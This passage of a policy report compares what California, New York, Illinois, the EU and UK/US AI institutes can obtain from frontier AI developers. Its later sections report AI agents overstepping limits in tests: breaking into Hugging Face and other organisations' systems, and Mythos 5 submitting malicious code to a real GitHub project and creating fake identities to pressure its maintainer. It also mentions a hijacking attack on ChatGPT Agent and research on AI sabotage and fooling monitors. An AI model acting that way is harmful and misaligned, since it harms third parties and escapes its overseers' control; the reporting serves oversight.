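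SB 53 does not let Cal OES or the attorney general demand the full assessment, question its author or visit the company. The attorney general could presumably seek the assessment in a lawsuit, or try to use the investigative powers that SB 53 leaves in place under other laws. But a vague or reassuring summary is unlikely to give officials grounds to sue or investigate.

### New York's filings go to a bank regulator

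New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required developers to show unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. The final amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, removed both requirements.

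The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the final text, describes the internal-use summary in almost the same words as SB 53, so a New York summary could leave out the same things. But in New York a developer needs the regulator's agreement to file less often than every three months. The regulator may share summaries with other parts of government and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

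News reports can overstate the duty. New York's act requires developers to file only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the local radio station WRFA, describes them filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks".

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than in California. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it has less excuse to put off a formal conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

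The act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A developer could argue that this excludes a model trained outside the state and used only by its San Francisco staff. The argument would probably fail once somebody in a New York office used the model.

The regulator is a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The act does not give DIGIT powers like those of a bank supervisor. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reprints a statement in which the governor's office said the new office would "assess large frontier developers", but the only passage in the act under which the department assesses developers is about charging them fees to cover DIGIT's costs.

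The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no examination powers, so it can't inspect a developer's premises, read its board papers, interview its risk staff or issue findings that the company must answer. DFS examines banks under other laws, and the act does not extend those powers to AI developers. The act leaves existing law in place, so the department might try to use a more general power, but it would need a legal basis outside the act.

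### How New York could ask for more

DIGIT still has better tools than Cal OES. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. Banks fund the OCC in a similar way. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. It also requires all large developers to name people to receive officials' questions, but doesn't specify that the company has to answer them.

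A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other reported information changes materially. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for not correcting false information. The attorney general must sue to obtain larger penalties for offences such as failing to send a summary. These penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

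DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more than the fines. The act lets it require additional reports that would help safety and transparency, such as information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. DIGIT could probably use this power to specify what a summary must contain, such as the number of internal users, the model's permissions and any unfinished tests. It might even require the full assessment, which would raise New York to the third level of access.

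Developers could challenge a demand for full assessments, because lawmakers chose to ask for summaries. Such a demand would also fall well short of an examination, because developers would send only the papers that a rule had described in advance, whereas a bank examiner who sees something odd in one document can ask for another.

DIGIT will need capable staff to use what it receives well. Its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026, and WRFA reported that more hires would follow. DFS employees with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already helping. For comparison, the New York Fed had about 21 people covering each of its largest banks in 2014.

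The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its researchers could supply technical knowledge that a financial regulator lacks. They could judge whether a framework was sensible, but they would need papers that the act does not oblige a company to give them to learn whether the company followed it.

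### Filing duties in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Developers file with the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

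Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again follows California's wording on the duty to file internal-use summaries. It sets no separate start date for this duty, which therefore seems to begin with the rest of the law in January 2027. Illinois will not require a safety framework until January 2028, so for a year its officials will receive summaries but will be unable to penalise a developer under Illinois law for breaching its framework, although California could do so.

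Illinois developers must send incident reports to both the agency and the attorney general, who can sue. SB 315 protects whistleblowers in much the same way as SB 53, and from 2028 it requires independent audits, which a later section covers. SB 315 doesn't give the agency a right to the assessments behind the summaries.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives summaries | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS | Emergency management agency |
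| Summaries due from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who sets a schedule other than quarterly | Developer | Developer, with DIGIT's agreement | Developer, with the agency's agreement |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

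Because the three states' requirements are worded so similarly, a developer can probably send much the same summary to each. All three agencies would then have the same few pages of information, unless New York used its power to ask for extra reports.

### Filings and enforcement by late 2026

Only California's filing duties were in force by late 2026. Cal OES's page does not show how many summaries the agency has received. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the summaries, so the public might never learn how many developers filed them or how often.

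New York was preparing to enforce its law. DIGIT's registration portal was open by November 2026, and large developers had until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would deal with companies that failed to register. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and that DFS guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries.

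DIGIT must publish its first annual report in 2028. Unlike California's report, it will include any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could use the report to describe common weaknesses in the summaries without naming companies, which would help outsiders judge a little better whether the filings were useful. Illinois will start publishing a similar report in 2029.

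### Federal efforts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration later published a National Policy Framework for AI that called for federal law to override state laws, including those that regulate AI development. In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that the New York and California laws could be "prime targets" for a challenge.

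An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Meanwhile, the states went ahead with their own laws. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, and Hochul made much the same complaint in September.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore keep a risk out of a developer's summary, even if the model posed that risk to people in California.

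All three states also let developers meet some duties by following a federal standard that the state has approved. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports, and developers must still send New York copies. In Illinois, a developer that follows an approved federal standard can count as complying with the whole act. The standard must have equivalent rules on incident reports and independent audits, but it doesn't have to require internal-use summaries. A new federal law could therefore end the summaries in Illinois without explicitly overriding the state's law.

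## What the European Commission can obtain under the AI Act

Officials get more information under the EU's AI Act than under the three state laws. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice also send their safety framework, and a detailed report on each model they put on the market, to the AI Office, which the Act treats as the same body as the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand further documents, test models itself and fine companies that refuse.

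### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to affect the EU market significantly or to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

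The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

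Incident reporting is the only duty that requires companies to give officials information automatically. The other duties require tests and risk assessments, which stay inside the company unless the Commission asks for them or the company has signed the Code.

The Code gives signatories two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so the Commission should hear about more thefts than California does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.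 OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The Framework and the Model Report

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing it doesn't prove compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), requires two main documents.

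The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It must explain:

- which events trigger a new evaluation of a model
- how the company sorts risks into tiers, and which risks it will accept
- when the company expects its models to pass the highest tier reached so far
- how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions
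- who is responsible for managing the risks

A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After launch, the signatory must review the Framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in the risks casts doubt on it.

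The second document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company must write before it places a model on the market. It covers how the company identified and analysed the model's risks, what safeguards it chose, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. Small companies may give less detail. Signatories must keep the report up to date, and for their most capable models they must normally update it at least every six months. They must also repeat the full risk assessment if they substantially change how a model is used, which could include giving a released model much wider permissions inside the company.

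Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Officials reading the report on a model that the company sells could therefore learn that the model also helps to train its successor. They might still have to ask how many staff use it and with what permissions.

A Model Report is much harder to write evasively than a California internal-use summary. The invented company from earlier sections would have trouble leaving out the sabotage attempts its monitoring system missed, because the report has to explain why the safeguards are adequate. But the company built its model for its own engineers, and a signatory has to provide a report only when it places a model on the market.

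The Code also requires signatories to keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years. An EU official who doubts a Model Report should therefore be able to ask for the papers behind it, even after the people who wrote them have left.

### Who answers for the risks

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories must say who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors them and who checks that the whole process is adequate. The overseer can be the board of directors or another suitably independent body, such as a council. Signatories must also give everyone in these roles enough resources and promote "a healthy risk culture".

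The AI Office can therefore learn from the Framework which body is supposed to oversee risk and ask what that body received. This partly solves the problem of knowing whose papers to request from a company like Google DeepMind. The Code does not require the company to send the board's minutes with the Framework.

Another commitment requires signatories to decide whether to proceed with a model's "development", release or "use" based on whether they find the risks acceptable. Decisions about internal use should therefore leave records too. The directors may not have made those decisions, since the Code lets each company divide the work to suit its structure.

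### Who has signed the Code

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the original list.

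Companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice still have all the duties in Article 55, but they must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. Meta hasn't signed, so the Commission can't count on receiving a Model Report from it in the usual form and may have to demand the same information piece by piece. Signing also benefits companies because the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

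### Demanding documents under Article 91

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act, published on the Commission's website, set out its legal powers. Officials usually start with "technical compliance dialogues", which they have held with developers since 2025 to discuss how each company assesses its risks. They describe these dialogues as their first choice even now that they have stronger powers. The dialogues resemble a bank supervisor's regular meetings, but a developer can end them or send whoever it likes.

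If a dialogue doesn't produce enough information, the Commission can send a request under Article 91. It can ask for the documents the Act requires the developer to write, and for "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

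Like a bank supervisor, the Commission can request information without first accusing the company of anything. But it has to explain why each item is necessary, and it has to know roughly what information exists.

The company's authorised representatives or lawyers answer the Commission's requests under Article 91, and the company remains responsible if the answers are incomplete or misleading. The Commission could ask in writing why a safety team's tests were unfinished, but Article 91 gives it no right to hear the answer from the researcher who ran them.

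### Testing the model under Article 92

The AI Office's next step is to evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. Before it asks for access, it can discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company.

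*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while testers interact with it, and to have every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

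The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must check whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

On paper, this technical access is about as good as outside evaluators could hope for. Testers could run the sabotage tests that the invented company's safety team never finished. They would be unlikely to find out that the head of safety had asked for a month's delay, because that would be in an email or a meeting record, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91.

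The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' claims, according to the German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Requiring changes and imposing fines

Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it has learned. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers during discussions to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

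Article 93 lets the Commission ask for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but oddly it does not mention Article 55. If a developer's risk assessment is poor, the Commission seems to need an evaluation of the model before it can ask for better safeguards. It can still fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

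Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the relevant rules of the Act
- ignores a request for information, or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer
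- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access to a model

The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process could take a long time, so the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. The rules don't specify whether the Commission could stop the company's own staff from using the model.

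Developers have had to comply with the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models already on the market on 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Premises, staff and board papers

The Commission can enter a developer's offices and interview its staff under a part of the AI Act that the EU added in July 2026. Articles 91 to 93 give it neither power. According to the text of *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its books and data, seal rooms, ask staff to explain documents, and record the answers.

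These powers cover certain AI systems, meaning finished products or tools, but not the models inside them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they apply to systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and to systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model seems to qualify.

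An inspection of the chatbot might turn up papers about the model. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes seem broad enough to include a case about the model. However, officials must tell the company what the inspection is about, and a court might object if the chatbot was only a pretext. They also have no right to enter premises outside the EU, and many frontier developers have their headquarters, and probably most of their risk staff, in the United States.

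No article of the AI Act mentions board minutes, but the Commission could probably demand particular minutes under Article 91 if it needed them to judge compliance. For example, if a Framework makes a board committee responsible for overseeing systemic risk, the minutes of the meeting at which the committee discussed a model would be good evidence of whether it did that job. A request for every board paper of the past three years would be much harder to justify. The Act protects confidential information that the Commission obtains, as a later section explains.

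The table shows where these powers fall on the six-level scale of access. Evaluations under Article 92 don't fit the scale well, because officials can get deep access to a model without necessarily seeing any of the company's papers.

| Level of access | What the Commission can obtain |
|---|---|
| Published document | Summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, where signatories publish them |
| Filed summary | Serious incident reports |
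| Full assessment | Model Reports and unredacted Frameworks from signatories; risk assessments from others on request |
| Underlying records | Documents necessary to assess compliance, on request under Article 91 |
| Interviews with staff and directors | Voluntary dialogues about models; questions to staff during inspections of certain AI systems |
| Continuing presence | None |

Employees can also approach the AI Office through its whistleblower channel. A tip might give the Commission the detail it needs to write a precise request.

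### The first requests for information

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this to Euractiv but would not name the companies. The French financial site Boursorama reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) that the information requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as the safety and security of models.

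The safety inquiry may have involved fewer than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, the 30 or more companies were those that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. A separate set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Virkkunen reportedly said these went to developers of some of the most advanced models, but nobody has published how many.

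The requests followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously threatened a recall over specific incidents.

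A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the answers, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power.

### Models that never reach the EU market

It is disputed whether any of this applies to a model that a developer uses only in-house. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. It also excludes research, testing and development before that point, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets these provisions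 as covering only models placed on the EU market.

The best argument for wider coverage comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service "for own use in the Union". The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

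Suppose the invented company lets engineers in a Paris office use its coding agent, an AI system built on the company's own model. The Commission could argue that the company has put the agent into service in the EU and therefore placed the model on the market. If that is right, the company would have the duties in Article 55 and, if it had signed the Code, would have to provide a Model Report.

The company could point out that a recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and that the binding definition requires a commercial supply. It might also call the agent's work research and development, although this would be less convincing if the agent wrote code for the company's products every day. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rules can apply to models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The company's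 safest course would be to keep the agent away from its EU staff, because the Commission would have very little basis for a case if only people in San Francisco used it.

Kwon and Casper see this unclear scope as one of three gaps. The other two, they argue, are that models are checked at particular moments while internal systems keep changing, and that officials may not know enough about an internal system to ask about it. The Code's duty to update reports helps with the timing gap once a model is on the market, but not before.

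The Commission gets some early warning. A developer that plans to sell a model must notify the Commission while still developing it, and the forecasts in the developer's Framework should indicate when it expects more dangerous models. The Commission could also try to use Article 91 to ask about an unreleased model if this was necessary to check a released one, for example if both ran on the same servers and an attacker had broken into them. A developer that refused would risk a fine, and its appeal might lead the Court of Justice to decide how far the Act reaches.

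## What government AI institutes receive under voluntary agreements

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model, but UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, can only ask for access. They have still been given a lot. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. That was three months before the Commission could demand any access.

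### From two companies to five

Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, according to its own index of posts. That April it agreed with its new US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

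The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The US institute became CAISI, and by October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

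More companies have joined since. UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026. On the same day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

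An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave US officials a second way to see new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form". The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". The government can then access a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to selected "trusted partners". A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

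The administration finalised the details of its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Groups from the left and the right asked for its release in a joint letter (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

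Secrecy makes it hard to check the government's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models first.

### Models, safeguards and internal documents

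The developers have described what they hand over in more detail than the institutes have. The most useful accounts are two posts from September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which cover five kinds of material.

**Models before release.** Anthropic let both institutes test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before releasing the models. UK AISI also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its users' intentions. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had Mythos and Fable, two advanced Anthropic models, before release.

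Developers frequently give CAISI models with fewer safeguards or none, because a released model refuses many dangerous requests and testers can't easily tell whether it has the relevant knowledge. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, which let testers develop an attack on the least protected version and then refine it against better protected ones.

Anthropic gave both institutes early, non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful use, along with the scores the classifiers assigned to each attempt, whereas a real attacker would see only whether an attempt had worked. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue testing.

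**Reasoning traces.** OpenAI uses AI models to monitor other models' conversations for signs of misuse. To help UK AISI's testers find weaknesses faster, OpenAI let them read these monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

UK AISI received OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its "safeguards reports".

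Of the material the institutes are known to have received, these documents are the closest to a bank examiner's files, but nearly all of them concern how to stop outsiders from misusing a product. A supervisor would also want to know how the developer decides what its own staff may do with a model.

The time institutes get with a model varies a lot. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic mentions daily contact during critical phases but does not say how long any single test lasted.

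The institutes can publish at least some of what they find. UK AISI reports results for named models, such as its spring 2026 finding that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. NIST gave only the total number of CAISI's evaluations and did not name the unreleased models. Developers may have a right to review or delay the institutes' reports, but neither company's post mentions such a right.

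### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5

Two recent tests show what an institute can learn by experimenting on a model. Both involve supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

UK AISI had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. AISI reports that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

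The attacks were simulated, so the testers could let the model continue without harming anyone. The comparison suggests Astra is more prone to this behaviour than its predecessors, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would see it. The finding may be more relevant to a developer's own staff than to customers if staff use the model with fewer safeguards.

UK AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released its own account of the model's risks, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It's unclear whether OpenAI knew the result before that release. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

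In the second test, in late July 2026, UK AISI set AI agents two hacking challenges on simulated networks, but the agents could also reach the real internet. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action online over 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted on Willison's blog. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent targeted real people or organisations in ten runs. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, both in versions that customers can't buy.

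In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, then created fake identities to pressure the person running the project into accepting it. The attack failed. UK AISI and Anthropic investigated and published their findings on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the findings.

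UK AISI found that the model often acknowledged that its actions would cause harm and continued. In its reasoning, it frequently excused itself by treating real targets as simulated. Anthropic replayed the original run many times from one point in its record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The replays began when an attack was already likely, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would attack from the start of a task.

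The investigators needed the full record of the run and the model's reasoning to work this out. A summary of test scores might have shown only that Mythos 5 failed a hacking challenge.

The incident is also a reason for caution about technical access, because officials with such access could accidentally release an agent that attacks a stranger's software project. Reading minutes carries a risk of leaks, but not of this kind of accident. UK AISI has since changed its security arrangements, but wrote on 1 October that some of the work was unfinished.

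### What the agreements are not known to provide

The two companies' posts and NIST's announcement don't mention giving an institute board papers or internal audit reports. This is fairly weak evidence that the institutes never see them, because the posts are about security testing and none of the three reproduces the agreements. An agreement could contain an unpublished clause on governance documents, or a company could have shared some informally.

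A little more is known about access to staff. UK AISI's testers regularly met OpenAI's technical teams, and CAISI had similar contact with Anthropic. These conversations could be very frank. But there is no public sign that an institute can insist on speaking to a particular researcher or to any director, or on doing so without the company's managers present.

It is also unclear how much the institutes know about internal deployment. CAISI knows of some unreleased models because it has tested them, but no published term requires a developer to tell the institutes about every model it uses in-house or to report that it has given one wider permissions. The executive order's 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, so a model that the company keeps entirely to itself might never reach that stage.

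Some of UK AISI's newer work bears more directly on risks inside AI companies. In April 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a job that models increasingly do inside the companies that build them. In July it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models. Officials could learn from the results whether a monitor can catch a dishonest model, but they would still have to ask the company how many of its internal systems the monitor covers.

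Developers can be less open with people whose help they don't want. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the company had not answered the question and had withheld the logs he asked for. An institute might get a better answer in private, because Anthropic wants its help. If it didn't, it could do little more than ask again.

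US officials have begun to ask for more information about incidents. The administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. A week later, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published guidance that leaves this reporting largely voluntary. Companies should meet their existing legal duties and may choose whether to share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance covers pre-release models and other non-public systems. If companies followed it, CAISSI would hear about many failures that California's reporting duties don't cover.

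### The case for voluntary access

The institutes and developers defend the arrangement mainly by arguing that it works. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They looked harmless until CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, whereas the bank examiners' findings described earlier took well over a year to resolve on average.

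The comparison is loose, since a bank may have to rebuild a whole department to satisfy its examiners. But a legal power to demand access probably wouldn't have made OpenAI faster, and the formal steps could have slowed it down.

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that long collaborations find more than single pre-release tests, because the testers get to know the system. One attack by government testers led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, when it might otherwise have patched a single vulnerability. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone trying to defeat them would set off so many warnings that the company would probably ban them before they succeeded.

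According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose gives developers a self-interested reason to cooperate, since they get expert help from people who can't fine them for what they find, including knowledge of weapons and intelligence work that they would struggle to hire. If an institute could punish developers, they might share fewer early prototypes and involve their lawyers more.

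The UK government has shown little interest in changing this. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would give UK AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The weakness in this defence is that its best examples are flaws the companies wanted to fix. No developer gains from letting strangers hijack its customers' accounts. A developer would find it much harder to accept a finding that it should stop using its best model to write its own code, and the successes of 2025 are a poor guide to how it would respond. Bank supervisors also rely on cooperation most of the time, but banks know that supervisors can eventually compel them to act.

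### How access stopped and started in 2026

A developer that grants access voluntarily also chooses the model, the timing and the scope. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May 2026, and the two then negotiated for months over what kind of access ENISA would get. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

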